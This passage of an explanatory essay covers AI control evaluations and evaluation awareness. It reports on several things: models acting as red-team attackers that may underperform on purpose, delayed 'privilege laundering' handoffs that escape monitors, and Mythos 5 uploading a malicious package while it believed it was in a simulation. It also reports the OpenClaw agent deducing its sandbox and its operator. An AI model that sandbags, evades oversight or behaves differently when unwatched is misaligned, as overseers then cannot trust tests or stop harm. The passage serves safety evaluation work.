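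This approach is useful because developers can't be certain of a model's motives. A model that behaved well in a thousand ordinary tests might still behave badly in a situation nobody tried. If the safeguards would stop even a determined agent, developers don't have to rely as much on predicting its motives. A safeguard that passed such a test would also offer some protection against overeager or careless agents, which don't deliberately try to avoid it.

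An evaluation of privilege laundering has to continue until the later executor has run, and it should record when the safeguards detect a problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action, such as sandboxes and pull request reviews. Monitoring after the fact may still be in time to stop a delayed handoff.

The results of a control evaluation are only as good as the attacker. An attack may fail because the attacker lacked skill, and a model playing the attacker may do less than it can. The *Risk Report* lists as one limitation of its assessment the possibility that models have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes.

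Another difficulty is that a good result for one safeguard may not apply to the whole system. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) originally overstated how much of the company's monitoring had been adversarially tested. Anthropic corrected it three days later to clarify that the testing covered one key component, not the full system.

A control evaluation does not show how often an agent would attempt harm in practice, and a company needs to know that as well as how reliably its safeguards stop attempts. Safeguards that stop 90% of attempts may be adequate if attempts are very rare and the damage is reversible, but not if an agent tries every day.

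### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. It weakens the evidence on unprompted behaviour because the model may act differently in real use.

Anthropic measures the effect of evaluation awareness partly by examining a model's internal activity. An investigator reviews each test transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

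These scores do not show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. The central complaint in cheema's post, which seems fair, is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Awareness does not necessarily improve behaviour. A model may be more careful if it thinks somebody is checking its conduct, which would make the measured rate too low, or less careful if it thinks its surroundings are fictional and expects no real consequences. Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation when it uploaded the malicious package. In the British incident, AISI could not determine when the agent understood that its actions were real, and describes the evidence as mixed.

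Comparing transcripts that show awareness with those that don't would not settle the question. An obvious gap in a scenario's sandbox may make the model more likely both to exploit the gap and to show awareness, so the two groups would differ in more than awareness. A more informative test would run the same scenario in versions that differ only in how artificial they look.

Making a test look real is difficult. In April 2026, AISI described putting the agent OpenClaw in a sandbox and trying to hide where it was running. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Tests for delayed effects may be especially hard to disguise, because they need a machine with believable scheduled jobs, old files and other users. Monitoring agents during ordinary work avoids much of this problem, but the events it looks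 for are very rare, and it will miss delayed ones unless it also covers the programs that run after the agent has finished.
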